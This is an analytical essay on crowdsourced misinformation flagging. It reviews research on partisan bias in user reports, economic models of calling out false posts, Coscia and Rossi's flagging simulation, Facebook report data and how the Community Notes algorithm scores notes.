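Which party shows the bias seems to depend on what people are reporting. In *Social bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025) asked 316 Democrats and Republicans to flag offensive comments about one of the two parties. Republicans flagged 55 percent of the abuse aimed at their own party and 42 percent of that aimed at Democrats, while Democrats flagged about 46 percent of each. This is the reverse of the pattern for false headlines, so neither study is good evidence that one party is generally fairer when reporting posts.

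### How often people stay silent

Platforms don't usually publish how much of their content users flag, so the available figures come mostly from surveys. Enock and colleagues cite one in which 86 percent of social media users knew they could report posts and 60 percent of those had done so at least once, which is about half of all users. In a survey by the British regulator Ofcom, 20 percent of internet users said they had reported the last harmful thing they came across. Both surveys covered harmful content in general, and people may remember the posts they reported better than the ones they ignored, so the rate for false posts could be much lower.

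Public corrections are not much more common. *Online Silence*, a review of why people leave misinformation unchallenged, cites a British survey in which 58 percent of respondents had seen content they thought was false, but only 21 percent said they had done something to correct it. In an American survey about COVID-19, 35 percent of those who had seen misinformation said they had corrected someone. In Singapore, 73 percent of social media users said they ignored fake news posts.

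The review draws three explanations from research on employees who notice a problem and say nothing. Some think speaking up would change nothing, some fear the consequences, and some want to spare others embarrassment. These motives can be strong even when silence is dangerous. In a study of airline crews, captains worried about embarrassing first officers, and first officers worried that captains would see them as troublemakers. Ben might likewise say nothing about the meter story to avoid an argument at the next family dinner.

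Fear and tact should matter less for flags, because Anna would not learn who had reported her post. The effort of reporting and the belief that the platform will do nothing would still matter. *Online Silence* notes that reporting takes several steps and gives users no chance to explain themselves. If these are the main obstacles, shortening the form and telling users what happened to their reports might help more than protecting their privacy. But the review draws mostly on studies of workplaces and classrooms, and its explanations for silence online are untested hypotheses.

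### A model of checking and calling out

Economists have modelled how the expected reactions of an audience affect what people do with a doubtful story. In *A Model of Online Misinformation*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024) assume that a user can ignore an article, call it out as misinformation or share it. The user's payoff is

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the user ignores it} \\ \tilde{u}\,\mathbf{1}_M - \tilde{c} & \text{if the user calls it out} \\ u\,\mathbf{1}_T - c\,\mathbf{1}_M + \kappa S - dD & \text{if the user shares it} \end{cases}$$

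Here $\mathbf{1}_T$ is 1 if the article is truthful and 0 if it contains misinformation, and $\mathbf{1}_M$ is the reverse. Calling an article out takes $\tilde{c}$ in effort and brings a reward of $\tilde{u}$ if the article contains misinformation. A user who shares gains $u$ if the article is truthful and loses $c$ if it isn't. The user also gains κ for each of the S friends who share it further and loses d for each of the D friends who call it out.

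Users don't know whether an article is truthful, so they judge it by how reliable it looks and how well it fits their own views. In equilibrium, users whose views fit the article best share it, those whose views fit it worst call it out, and those in between ignore it.

Suppose Anna thinks the meter story is 75 percent likely to be true, and Ben thinks it is 25 percent likely. Let $u$ and $\tilde{u}$ be 1, $c$ be 2, $\tilde{c}$ be 0.5 and $d$ be 0.1. Ben expects a payoff of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 from calling the story out, so he does. Anna would expect −0.25, so she doesn't. Before any reactions from friends, sharing is worth 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25 to her.

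If five of Anna's ten friends are like Ben, she expects five of them to call her out. This lowers the value of sharing to −0.25, so she ignores the story. If only one friend is like Ben, sharing is worth 0.15, so she shares it. (The reward for further shares, left out here, would widen the difference.) Her belief in the story is the same in both cases. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the discipline effect, because the prospect of criticism makes people more careful about what they share.

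Like-minded clusters also make it harder for an article to reach new groups. For reliable articles, this loss outweighs the weaker discipline, so separating users by their views reduces sharing, but for very unreliable articles the weaker discipline matters more and separation increases sharing. A platform trying to maximize sharing would therefore show unreliable articles only to people likely to agree with them and connect everyone for reliable ones. Real platforms have less control because users choose many of their own connections, and on Facebook, ranking has had a modest measured effect on who sees opposing news.

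The 2024 model doesn't let users check an article, but an earlier version did. In the slides for *Misinformation* (2021), the same economists let users share an article, drop it, or inspect it at a cost K before sharing. Exposing a false article that is already spreading widely earns a reward δ. Sharing a false article that someone later exposes brings a penalty C, which counts for less the later it comes.

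Let π be the user's belief that the article is truthful, s the value of the shares a false article would collect before anyone exposed it, and h the chance of exposure, reduced to allow for delay. Checking is then better than sharing at once if

$$(1-\pi)(\delta + hC - s) > K$$

Agreement among friends affects both h and s. Suppose Anna is again 75 percent sure of the story, δ is 1, C is 4 and K is 0.8. In a mixed audience, h might be 0.9 and s 0.6. The left side is then 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is more than K, so she checks. Among like-minded friends, h might be 0.1 because few of them would check, and s might be 1 because more of them would pass the story on. The left side falls to 0.1, and she shares without checking. Her friends make the same calculation, so each person who stops checking gives the others less reason to check. In an article for VoxEU, the economists conclude that users in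 such groups "fact-check much less".

Experimental support for this reasoning is mixed. Bodishtianu and colleagues found that people who meant to discuss an item with family or friends were somewhat more likely to check it, which is consistent with concern about how others will react. But intending to repost an item made no clear difference. Paying people for correct answers, first 20 cents and later a dollar each, also made no clear difference, although the model implies that people should check more when mistakes cost them more. However, participants were already using most of their free checks, which left little room for an increase.

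The 2024 model also leaves out a likely reason why people in like-minded groups stay silent. In the model, the cost of calling out an article, $\tilde{c}$, is the same whoever posted it and whoever is watching. If Carla came to doubt the meter story, she would call it out as readily among Anna's friends as among strangers. But contradicting Anna's friends would probably have worse consequences for her, since groups can penalise members merely for not sharing what the others share. If $\tilde{c}$ depended on the audience, the model could explain why people who doubt a story keep quiet. The cost of an anonymous flag should still be about the same in either group.

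### People who correct their own side

Some people do correct those close to them. *Online Silence* cites research by Edson Tandoc and colleagues in which people were more likely to correct friends and relatives than others, and other work suggesting that people are more motivated to object when a false post threatens their standing in a group. Carla dislikes the company as much as Anna does, but she might fear that a silly story about spying meters will discredit her real complaints about the company's bills. She would then have a reason, which Ben lacks, to stop the story.

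Such corrections may not produce any flags. In interviews in Vietnam, also cited in the review, people's willingness to correct someone depended partly on how close they were to that person and whether they could do it privately. If Carla messages Anna privately and Anna deletes the post, the platform receives no report. A lack of flags from a like-minded group is therefore weak evidence that nobody in it has doubts.

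Users' corrections can also do harm. Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025) tested comments on true and false news posts in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom in *The Power of the Crowd*. Corrective comments made false posts seem less accurate, but mistaken corrections did the same to true posts. Readers seemed to treat the comments as warning signs rather than think through the arguments. A confident but wrong reply from one of Anna's friends could therefore make readers doubt an accurate post by Ben.

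Strong political feelings don't necessarily stop people from flagging, either. Martel and his co-authors showed 2,380 Americans a simulated news feed and asked them to flag posts they believed were false and explain why. More politically motivated participants flagged more posts and aimed more of their flags at the other side, but they were at least as good as others at picking out the false ones. Asking everyone to look for falsehoods probably made accuracy matter more than it does in an ordinary feed. Even so, the people most willing to flag the meter story are likely to be committed opponents of its message, and they can't flag it if it never leaves Anna's circle.

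## Where users' flags land instead

People who would flag the meter story seldom see it, but they do flag other posts. In *Distortions of political bias in crowdsourced misinformation flagging*, Coscia and Rossi (2020) looked at Italian links that Facebook had sent to its outside fact-checkers. Of the ten websites with the most such links, nine were major newspapers and news sites and one was a satirical site, Lercio. The fact-checkers found the news reports to be true. To explain this, Coscia and Rossi built a simulation in which confirmation bias and homophily cause most flags to fall on accurate news from moderate sources.

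### How the simulation works

Each news source in the simulation has a popularity, a polarity and a truthfulness. Popularity is the number of followers. Most sources have only one, and a few have thousands. Polarity is a political position between −1 and 1, and most sources are close to 0. Truthfulness, t, runs from 0 to 1 and falls as a source becomes more extreme:

$$t = 1 - |p| + \varepsilon$$

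Here p is the source's polarity and ε is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05.

The roughly 16,000 users have only a polarity, which follows the same bell-shaped distribution. Each source's followers are the users closest to it in polarity. Users also have friends, mostly in communities of people with similar views, and friends' polarities correlate at about 0.89.

Every source publishes one item, which has the same polarity and truthfulness as the source. Its followers see the item, as do the friends of anyone who reshares it. Each user who sees it gives it a score for how unacceptable it is. Coscia and Rossi's formula simplifies to

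$$\text{score} = \frac{d}{d+t}$$

where d is the distance between the user's polarity and the item's. If the score is below a threshold ρ, the user reshares the item. If it is above a higher threshold φ, the user flags it. In between, the user does neither.

Suppose polarity measures distrust of the power company, and Anna's is 0.80 and Ben's is −0.20. The meter story comes from a page with a polarity of 0.79 and a truthfulness of 0.21. A neutral newspaper with a truthfulness of 1 reports that the meters passed an inspection. With ρ at 0.08 and φ at 0.3, Anna and Ben would respond as follows.

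| User and item | Distance | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, meter story | 0.01 | 0.045 | Reshares |
| Anna, newspaper report | 0.80 | 0.44 | Flags |
| Ben, meter story | 0.99 | 0.83 | Flags, if he sees it |
| Ben, newspaper report | 0.20 | 0.17 | Neither |

Anna shares the false story and flags the true one. Ben would flag the false story, but he doesn't follow the page and is unlikely to have a friend who reshares it.

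At these thresholds, a user reshares an item if d is less than about 0.09t and flags it if d is more than about 0.43t. Users' polarities have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so roughly a quarter of users would reshare the newspaper report if they saw it, and about 9 percent would flag it. Only about six of the 16,000 would reshare the meter story if they saw it, and nearly everyone else would flag it. The meter story still gets few flags because hardly anyone sees it, while the newspaper report spreads widely enough to reach the minority who object to it.

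### Results and variants

Coscia and Rossi ran the simulation 50 times for each of several values of φ. When φ was 0.3 or lower, most flags went to neutral and truthful items. These flags came mainly from extreme users who didn't follow the sources but saw the items through friends. At 0.4 and above, this pattern no longer held, partly because fewer than 1 percent of users are then far enough from a perfectly neutral and truthful item to flag it. Coscia and Rossi prefer the lower values because these better reproduce the Italian data. But their statement that even extremely tolerant users would mostly flag neutral content seems too strong.

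The comparison model leaves out polarity. Users follow sources at random, friends need not be alike, and an item's score is 1 − t. In this model, most flags go to untruthful items, as a platform would want.

When Coscia and Rossi removed homophily, keeping users' political bias but letting them make friends regardless of polarity, flags reached more extreme sources and the flagged items were less truthful on average. Replacing the communities with a random network had a small opposite effect, perhaps because true items then spread more easily and reached more users who objected to them. Giving sources the activity levels of real Facebook pages made almost no difference. Giving users individual thresholds made flags slightly less useful, but only at high values of φ.

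### Assumptions behind the result

If a user and an item have the same polarity, d is 0 and so is the score, however untruthful the item is. Users therefore never flag a falsehood that exactly matches their own slant, and the simulation has nobody like Carla, who dislikes the company but might still want to stop a silly story about it. Real partisans seem less lenient, since many of the Democrats in Appel and colleagues' survey were willing to report false headlines that favoured their own party.

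Research on abusive comments also suggests a limited bias. Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025), in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, report five experiments on party, vaccination, climate change and abortion. Participants' odds of flagging abuse were 17 to 63 percent higher when it targeted their own side. But what a comment said mattered far more than whom it attacked. In the last experiment, participants flagged 58.5 percent of abusive comments and 3.5 percent of merely critical ones. (Enock and colleagues cite Coscia and Rossi as showing that people are more likely to report opposing statements as false. The simulation assumes this, so it can't be evidence for it.)

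The simulation also ties an item's truthfulness to how neutral it is. Neutral items are always nearly true and extreme items are nearly always false, so the finding that neutral news attracts most flags is the same as the finding that true news does. A hoax about a cure for colds, with a polarity of 0 and a truthfulness of 0.2, can't occur in the simulation. If it did, about seven in ten users who saw it would flag it. The result may therefore apply to partisan falsehoods but not to false stories in general.

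Coscia and Rossi question whether real homophily is as strong as they assumed. With their correlation of 0.89, someone at 0.80 would have practically no friends on the other side of zero, but Bakshy and colleagues found that people's friends on Facebook shared a fair amount of opposing news. Since weaker homophily improved the flags in the simulation, real flags are probably more useful than the simulated ones.

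The simulation is unrealistic for popular extreme sources. If the page at 0.79 had 1,000 followers, they would have to include people with polarities as low as about 0.4, because there are so few extreme users. More than 900 would be far enough from the page to flag its story. Real users usually follow such a page because they like it. False stories can escape flags in the simulation only because most extreme sources have tiny audiences.

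In the 2020 simulation, nobody changes their views, friends or news sources. *How minimizing conflicts could lead to polarization on social media* (Coscia and Rossi, 2022) relaxes this assumption. Users' views move towards those of friends and news they find acceptable and away from those they don't, and users drop contacts whose views are too distant. A news source adopts the average polarity of its audience if this would bring it fewer flags. When users flagged readily, both users and sources tended to split into a moderate group and two extreme ones, but when users were more tolerant, they converged towards the middle.

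The newer simulation suggests that flags could make the problem worse by encouraging news sources to please a partisan audience. But its results vary greatly with the settings. Their correlation with the political leanings of Twitter users discussing abortion ranged from −0.49 with the worst settings to 0.72 with the best. The simulation also leaves out truthfulness and has users flag whatever is politically distant from them, so it can't show whether false stories would still escape flags once people can change their friends.

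### The Italian data

The Italian figures measure users' flags only indirectly, by counting the links from each website that Facebook sent to fact-checkers after software had filtered the flags. Coscia writes in the blog post *News on Social Media* that practically every link on Facebook gets at least one flag, so the filter strongly influences what the fact-checkers see. Etienne and Çelebi (2023) add in *Listen to What They Say* that fact-checkers review only posts that already have a certain number of views and reactions. This rule alone would favour well-known newspapers.

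Coscia and Rossi fitted a curve to the relationship between a website's traffic, V, and the number of its links sent to fact-checkers, F:

$$F = 1.22\,V^{0.2}$$

A website with a hundred times the traffic of another would have about 2.5 times as many links sent for checking, because 100 to the power of 0.2 is about 2.5. Relative to traffic, it would have only a fortieth as many. If these links are a fair guide to flags, popular sites draw more flags in total than small ones but far fewer per page view. Traffic here means visits to the whole website, and a site's popularity on Facebook may differ.

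The curve also fits the top of the list badly. It predicts about three links for *la Repubblica*, the newspaper with the most traffic of the ten, but the paper had 270. The curve doesn't account for the many articles a large newspaper publishes, each of which is another chance for a link to be flagged and checked.

A platform could try to correct for popularity by looking for posts with an unusually high number of flags per view. Coscia and Rossi argue that such a simple system wouldn't work, because reputable sites still topped the list after Facebook's filter had accounted for popularity and other factors. But they couldn't examine how the filter worked, and their list ranks websites by total links rather than links per view. Their data show that Facebook's procedure sent many true stories to fact-checkers, but not that dividing flags by views would do the same.

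The case for the model with polarity also depends largely on this curve. In the model without polarity, either all of a source's followers flag it or none do, so among the sources that get flagged, flags rise in direct proportion to followers. That implies an exponent of 1, compared with 0.2 in the data. Coscia and Rossi report a gap of 0.798 and rejected the model because of it. With polarity, the gap was never more than 0.5, and it was small for the best settings. But they could adjust two thresholds to match a single number, so a good fit is not strong support for the model.

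In the model without polarity, readers also never make mistakes. Readers with no political bias who sometimes flag true stories by mistake could produce the Italian pattern too, as in this invented example.

| Story | Views | Viewers who flag it | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| True story in a national newspaper | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| False story on a small site | 10,000 | 40 in 10,000 | 40 |

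These readers are 40 times as likely to flag the false story as the true one, but the true story still gets 2.5 times as many flags because the newspaper has a hundred times the audience. The numbers therefore match the fitted curve exactly. Coscia and Rossi did not test a model of this kind. Partisan flagging may well contribute to the Italian pattern, but the pattern could arise without it.

### Flags on French news links

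A later Facebook dataset is more informative because it counts the users who reported each link as false news and lists fact-checks separately, according to Facebook's *Private environment data tables*. Facebook randomly adds or subtracts up to ten from each report count to protect users' identities. In *Tu crois que c'est vrai?*, a French doctoral thesis, Berriche (2024) used this dataset to study 904 French-language links with at least 30 such reports and compared them with 1,548 links that French fact-checkers had rated false.

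| Type of site | Links users reported as false | Links fact-checkers rated false |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream media | 36.5% | not given here |
| Counter-information sites | 26.2% | 72.5% |

Mainstream, partisan and specialist media together supplied the remaining 27.5 percent of the links that fact-checkers rated false. Counter-information sites are those, such as Stop Mensonges ("Stop Lies"), that link to other French media but receive almost no links in return.

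These figures support Coscia and Rossi's basic observation, since users reported mainstream media more often than the sites that fact-checkers caught most often. But Berriche suggests that audience size explains this. Most people see far more of the mainstream media than of counter-information sites, so they have more opportunities to report it, even if they trust it more. Her comparison doesn't include view counts, so it can't show which sites had more reports per reader.

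The subjects of the reported links also suggest that politics is only part of the explanation. Fact-checks concentrated on religion, politics, the environment and health. Users reported links on these subjects too, but they also often reported links about entertainment, local life and the economy.

### What people report as false news

Understanding what users mean when they report a post requires reading the post. Etienne and Çelebi, who both work at Meta, reviewed 8,975 posts that Facebook and Instagram users in France, Britain and the United States had reported as false news in June 2020. They chose a varied sample and avoided repeats of the same post, so their figures describe the range of posts people report rather than the volume of reports.

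The researchers found that 41.8 percent of the posts made a contestable claim, meaning one that might be false and that someone could in principle check. Fact-checkers had confirmed 17.3 percent of these as false, or about 7 percent of all the posts.

| Type of reported post | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Confirmed false | 7% |
| Contestable claim, not confirmed false | 35% |
| Spam, scams or other likely rule-breaking | 20% |
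| Doubtful cases | 3% |
| Opinions, harmless jokes and posts with no relevant claim | 34% |

The 7 percent probably understates the share of false posts, because fact-checkers had not reviewed every post. The 41.8 percent may overstate the share of sincere reports. If any part of a post made a contestable claim, Etienne and Çelebi assumed that the user had reported it for that reason. A report from someone who believed the claim but disliked the poster would count as sincere.

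Etienne and Çelebi infer four kinds of reporting behaviour. Some people use the report button for posts they think are false. Others seem to use it to express dislike or annoy the person who posted. Opinions made up 22.3 percent of the reported posts on Facebook in the United States, and many other reported posts were pictures of happy couples or gym selfies. Etienne and Çelebi suspect envy, though they had no direct evidence of motives.

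A third behaviour is reporting a real problem under the wrong heading. Scams, spam and fake offers made up 58 percent of the French Instagram sample. Moderators often agreed that such posts, or violent and sexual ones, broke some other rule. "False news" was the last of eight options in one of Instagram's menus, so carelessness doesn't fully explain why users chose it.

Finally, some reports seem to be attempts to bring a troubling situation to the moderators' attention. These posts warned about a dishonest tradesman, for example, or accused a named person of racism. It was often unclear whether the person reporting wanted to help the accuser or protect the accused. When a post asked readers to report someone else's account, users often reported the post itself.

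The reports about opinions fit Coscia and Rossi's idea that people flag what they disagree with. But Etienne and Çelebi did not know the politics of the people who reported these posts, so they couldn't test whether the reports came from political opponents. The reports of gym selfies and the misfiled scams have little to do with political distance, and the simulation does not include users who report posts by mistake or because they resent someone else's happiness.

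Twitter had a similar experience when it began testing a button for reporting misleading posts in August 2021. Users submitted 3.73 million reports about 1.95 million tweets. Of the tweets that staff reviewed, fewer than 10 percent broke the rules, compared with 20 to 30 percent for reports about safety and abuse. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of site integrity, told users that many reports were off-topic, meaning the tweets contained no misinformation, according to Social Media Today. The company's rules covered only some subjects, such as COVID-19 and elections, so a tweet could be false without breaking them.

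Even noisy reports can be useful in large numbers. On Instagram, posts with contestable claims tended to collect more reports than irrelevant or misfiled ones. The count was less useful for telling contestable claims from opinions, at least below about 20,000 reports. Etienne and Çelebi trained a simple program to classify posts using the number of reports each had received under ten headings, such as spam, hate speech and false news. It was moderately successful without access to the posts themselves. A platform could use such a program to send misfiled scams to the right moderators instead of discarding the reports.

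### Weighting flags by reliability

A few people submit very large numbers of reports. Etienne and Çelebi found 43 Instagram users who had each made more than 1,000 false-news reports in 90 days. One had made 1,175 reports about 37 posts, or about 32 per post. Ten of those posts were in their sample, and all ten made contestable claims. Fact-checkers had confirmed that eight were false. Another user had made 2,962 reports about 60 posts, and ten of the 11 in the sample made contestable claims.

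These two users were much better than average at finding suspicious posts, though they may not be typical of heavy reporters. Their repeated reports also show why a platform should count how many people report a post rather than how many reports it receives, since one determined user could otherwise outweigh 30 others.

Etienne and Çelebi recommend giving more weight to reports from users whose earlier reports proved relevant. Coscia and Rossi also mention methods for identifying reliable users. The idea follows from the likelihood ratio. Suppose Ben flags 40 percent of the false posts he sees and 2 percent of the true ones. He is 20 times as likely to flag a post if it is false, so his likelihood ratio is 20. If 5 percent of posts are false, his flag raises the probability that a post is false from 5 to about 51 percent. Someone who flags 10 percent of all posts, whether true or false, has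 a likelihood ratio of 1, so their flags should count for nothing.

Scoring users by the share of their flags that fact-checkers confirm can be badly misleading when people see different feeds. Suppose only 1 percent of the posts in Ben's feed are false. Among 10,000 posts, he will flag 40 of the 100 false ones and 198 of the 9,900 true ones, so only 17 percent of his flags are correct. If half the posts in the careless user's feed are false, half of that user's flags will be correct, making the careless user look about three times as reliable as Ben.

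A platform can avoid this mistake because it knows which posts each person saw. It could compare how often a user flags false posts with how often they flag true ones. It would need to check a sample of posts that nobody flagged, as well as those that many people did. It might also need separate scores for each subject, since Ben may be much better at judging posts about electricity meters than posts about tax policy.

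Reliability scores also have to account for people who act together. If Ben flags the meter story and gets 50 friends to flag it without reading it, the platform receives 51 flags but only one person's judgement. Etienne and Çelebi cite research on groups that used mass reporting to silence their critics. Members of such a group could first build good records by flagging obvious hoaxes.

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies a related idea to organisations by requiring platforms to give priority to reports of illegal content from approved "trusted flaggers". *There is literally zero funding* (2026) examines their role. But most false stories are legal, so this rule would seldom help with a post like the one about the meters.

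Weighting can make better use of the flags a platform receives, but it can't produce flags in a group where nobody doubts the story. It also requires someone trustworthy to decide which earlier flags were right. Without outside fact-checkers, a platform needs another way to tell reliable flaggers from merely partisan ones.

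## Systems that require agreement between opposed users

A platform can't stop people from flagging posts for partisan reasons, but it can give extra weight to judgements that political opponents share. Ben may say a correction of the meter story is helpful because he has a good opinion of the company. Anna has no loyalty to the company, so that can't be her reason if she also says the correction is helpful.

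### Politically balanced crowds

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ordinary people could do the work of fact-checkers if both parties took part. Facebook supplied 207 articles, which its software had picked because they concerned politics or health, looked misleading or were spreading widely. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The researchers also recruited 1,128 Americans online, who each rated the accuracy of 20 randomly assigned articles from the headline and opening lines alone. The researchers then averaged these ratings in politically balanced groups.

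All three fact-checkers agreed on an article's category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only about half the time, and their accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The ratings of eight laypeople who could see the publisher's name correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. With 22 laypeople, the correlation rose to 0.66.

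This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than a single one. If fact-checkers correlate at 0.62 with each other, a fourth should correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. The crowd was therefore probably a little worse than a fourth fact-checker, but it was much cheaper and needed no research.

The laypeople also did not choose what they rated. On a real platform, users mostly judge posts that reach them and that they care about, so even a balanced membership can produce unbalanced ratings.

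### Whom contributors correct

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Contributors choose which posts and notes to evaluate. They write short notes on posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied the early data in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). According to the summary of their results in *Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter* (2023), contributors were more likely to write negative notes about political opponents' posts and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful.

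Later data show the same tendency. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) estimated the viewpoints of about 299,000 note writers from how they rated other people's notes. About 71 percent of these writers' notes appealed more to their own side, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

It isn't necessarily a problem if contributors choose which posts to correct along partisan lines, because partisan loyalty can motivate good corrections. The system then has to work out which notes are good, and contributors still have to see the posts. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) report in *Birdwatch* that contributors found most of the posts they annotated or rated during ordinary use of Twitter, and that people who followed a post's author were much more likely than others to write or rate notes on it.

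### How the algorithm scores a note

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, designed the algorithm to find notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

An actual rating counts as 1 if "helpful" and 0 if "not helpful". The general mean μ reflects how readily people call notes helpful. The rater term $i_u$ is higher for a lenient rater. The last part multiplies the rater's viewpoint score by the note's, which raises the predicted rating if the scores have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The note term $i_n$ is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms, and a note appears under the post only if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

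Nobody tells the system who is liberal or conservative. It estimates all the scores together from past ratings by minimising

$$\sum (r_{un}-\hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2+i_n^2+\mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)$$

where the penalties on the scores are also summed over raters and notes. The penalty on the mean and on the rater and note terms is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint scores. When a shared viewpoint could explain why people like a note, the algorithm therefore prefers that explanation to the note being helpful in general.

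Suppose raters like Ben have a viewpoint score of +1 and raters like Anna have −1. Suppose also that the general mean is 0.3 and every rater term is 0. Ben writes two notes. One is sarcastic and mocks people who believe the meter story, and the other plainly identifies the clock crystal and links to the manufacturer's parts list. An electricians' group also writes a note, which only people like Ben happen to rate.

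| Note | "Helpful" from raters like Ben | "Helpful" from raters like Anna | Overall | Note term | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.20 | No |
| Plain | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 75% | 0.45 | Yes |
| Electricians' | 20 of 20 | No ratings | 100% | 0.12 | No |

The sarcastic note gets a viewpoint score of 0.50. The predicted rating is then 0.3 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1 for Ben's side and 0.3 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 for Anna's, which matches how they rated it. The 18 people who liked it barely raise its note term, because their viewpoint already explains their approval. The plain note's viewpoint score is only 0.05, so its note term accounts for nearly all of its approval.

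The electricians' note may be excellent, but the algorithm can't determine whether Anna's side would like it. Because the penalties are unequal, it attributes about five-sixths of the note's appeal to viewpoint. A note needs ratings from both camps, which is a serious obstacle when a story circulates among like-minded people, because one camp may hardly ever see the post.

Twitter's earlier rule required 84 percent of a note's ratings to be "helpful". Under that rule, Twitter would have displayed the sarcastic note and the electricians' note and rejected the plain note.

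Wojcik and colleagues compared the new algorithm with the old rule in a December 2021 survey of Twitter users. Notes chosen by the algorithm made people 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by the old rule. But the researchers had used this survey to select the algorithm, so the 41 percent may partly reflect luck. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26 percent, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

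The algorithm also discards the ratings of some contributors. In the 2022 version, a rater's early ratings had to match notes' provisional verdicts at least 66 percent of the time. This and related filters removed about half of all raters. These filters keep out careless raters, but they could also remove someone who is often right when most others are wrong. X now runs several versions of the model together and has added checks, including a limit on how far a note's viewpoint score may be from zero.

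### Notes that disappear

A note's status can change as more ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. Only 10 percent appeared publicly, and 30.2 percent of those later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were about health or politics, or if they were on posts by accounts with many followers.

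After a note appeared, people who usually agreed with its author rated it more favourably than before, and people who usually disagreed rated it less favourably. Those who usually disagreed supplied only about 8 percent of the ratings in the four hours before and after the note appeared. When the researchers removed that group's later ratings and reran the algorithm, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that polarised rating, rather than poor quality, causes much of the disappearance of notes.

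That conclusion is plausible but not fully established. Removing a note's harshest critics will usually raise its score, even if the critics are right. Some notes may also appear before many opponents have seen them, in which case the rule works as Twitter designed it when it later removes them. Stronger evidence is that opponents turned against notes citing high-quality sources, which suggests that accuracy was not their main concern.

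Some of the opposition is organised. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs and gained "helpful" status in about three hours. The account that had posted the claim then asked more than 160,000 followers on Telegram, a messaging service, to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status about a day later. Researchers found at least 20 other cases in which this or another channel had made similar appeals.

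### A small number of raters

Most Community Notes contributors rate few notes. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that a fifth of the raters cast about four-fifths of the ratings. The most active raters were also the most partisan, and the most active tenth leaned towards defending posts by Republicans. The research team included Quattrociocchi and Cinelli, who also worked on the Italian Facebook studies.

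To measure these raters' influence, the researchers deleted their ratings and ran X's published code again. Without the ten most active people, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3 percent) lost their status. Deleting the 10,000 most active, who are about 0.8 percent of raters, changed more. (The paper gives this share as roughly 0.007 percent, which is an arithmetical slip.)

A 3 percent change is large for removing ten people out of 1.3 million, but those ten had rated a very large number of notes, and deleting that many ratings from anyone would probably push some notes across the threshold. The researchers also switched off a rule that stops X from rescoring notes after two weeks, so real notes are more stable than the simulated ones. The test shows that the system depends on its heaviest users, but not that they make it less accurate.

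### More than one kind of disagreement

Each rater has one viewpoint score, which in practice mostly separates left from right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings with two scores per rater. They also tested the second score on a later set of 55.7 million ratings, holding a few back from the fitting. Adding the second score reduced the typical error in predicting the held-back ratings from 0.309 to 0.290, and a third score hardly helped. The researchers interpret the second score as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and established media, because it mattered most for notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine.

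This second division affects what the public sees. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically, X had displayed 71.5 percent of those that divided raters least on the second score, but 11.7 percent of those that divided them most.

The dispute over the electricity meters is probably of this second kind. Carla and Anna might vote for different parties but both distrust the company. If they agreed on a note, it would look like agreement between opponents, even though they share the relevant belief. A note might convince people on Ben's side in both parties and still fail because people who distrust institutions rejected it.

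Adding a second score wouldn't solve this by itself. The notes that divided people over trust had low note terms in both versions of the model, so they would still fail the present rule. X would have to decide whether a correction should need support from people who distrust the institutions it cites. Requiring that support would make notes on vaccines even rarer, but if X dropped the requirement, the people it most needs to reach could see the system as another official source.

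X displayed about 27 percent of notes on scams and fraud, but only 9 percent on COVID-19 and vaccines, 7 percent on elections and 6 percent on Israel and Gaza. People on both sides dislike being cheated, but they may disagree about which election claims are misleading.

### How many false posts get a note

Three outside checks took posts already judged false or misleading and counted how many carried a note. Fortune (2024) reports one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning group that X has sued. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports another by NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, used posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Mantzarlis writes for Indicator, a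 publication about online deception, and formerly led an international network of fact-checkers.

| Check | Posts | Had a note |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, October 2024 | 283 misleading posts about US elections on X | 26% |
| NewsGuard, October 2026 | Posts on X with false claims about the US midterms | 6.9% |
| Mantzarlis, September 2026 | Posts on X that AFP had checked | 20.5% |
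| Mantzarlis, September 2026 | Posts on Instagram that AFP had checked | 3.0% |

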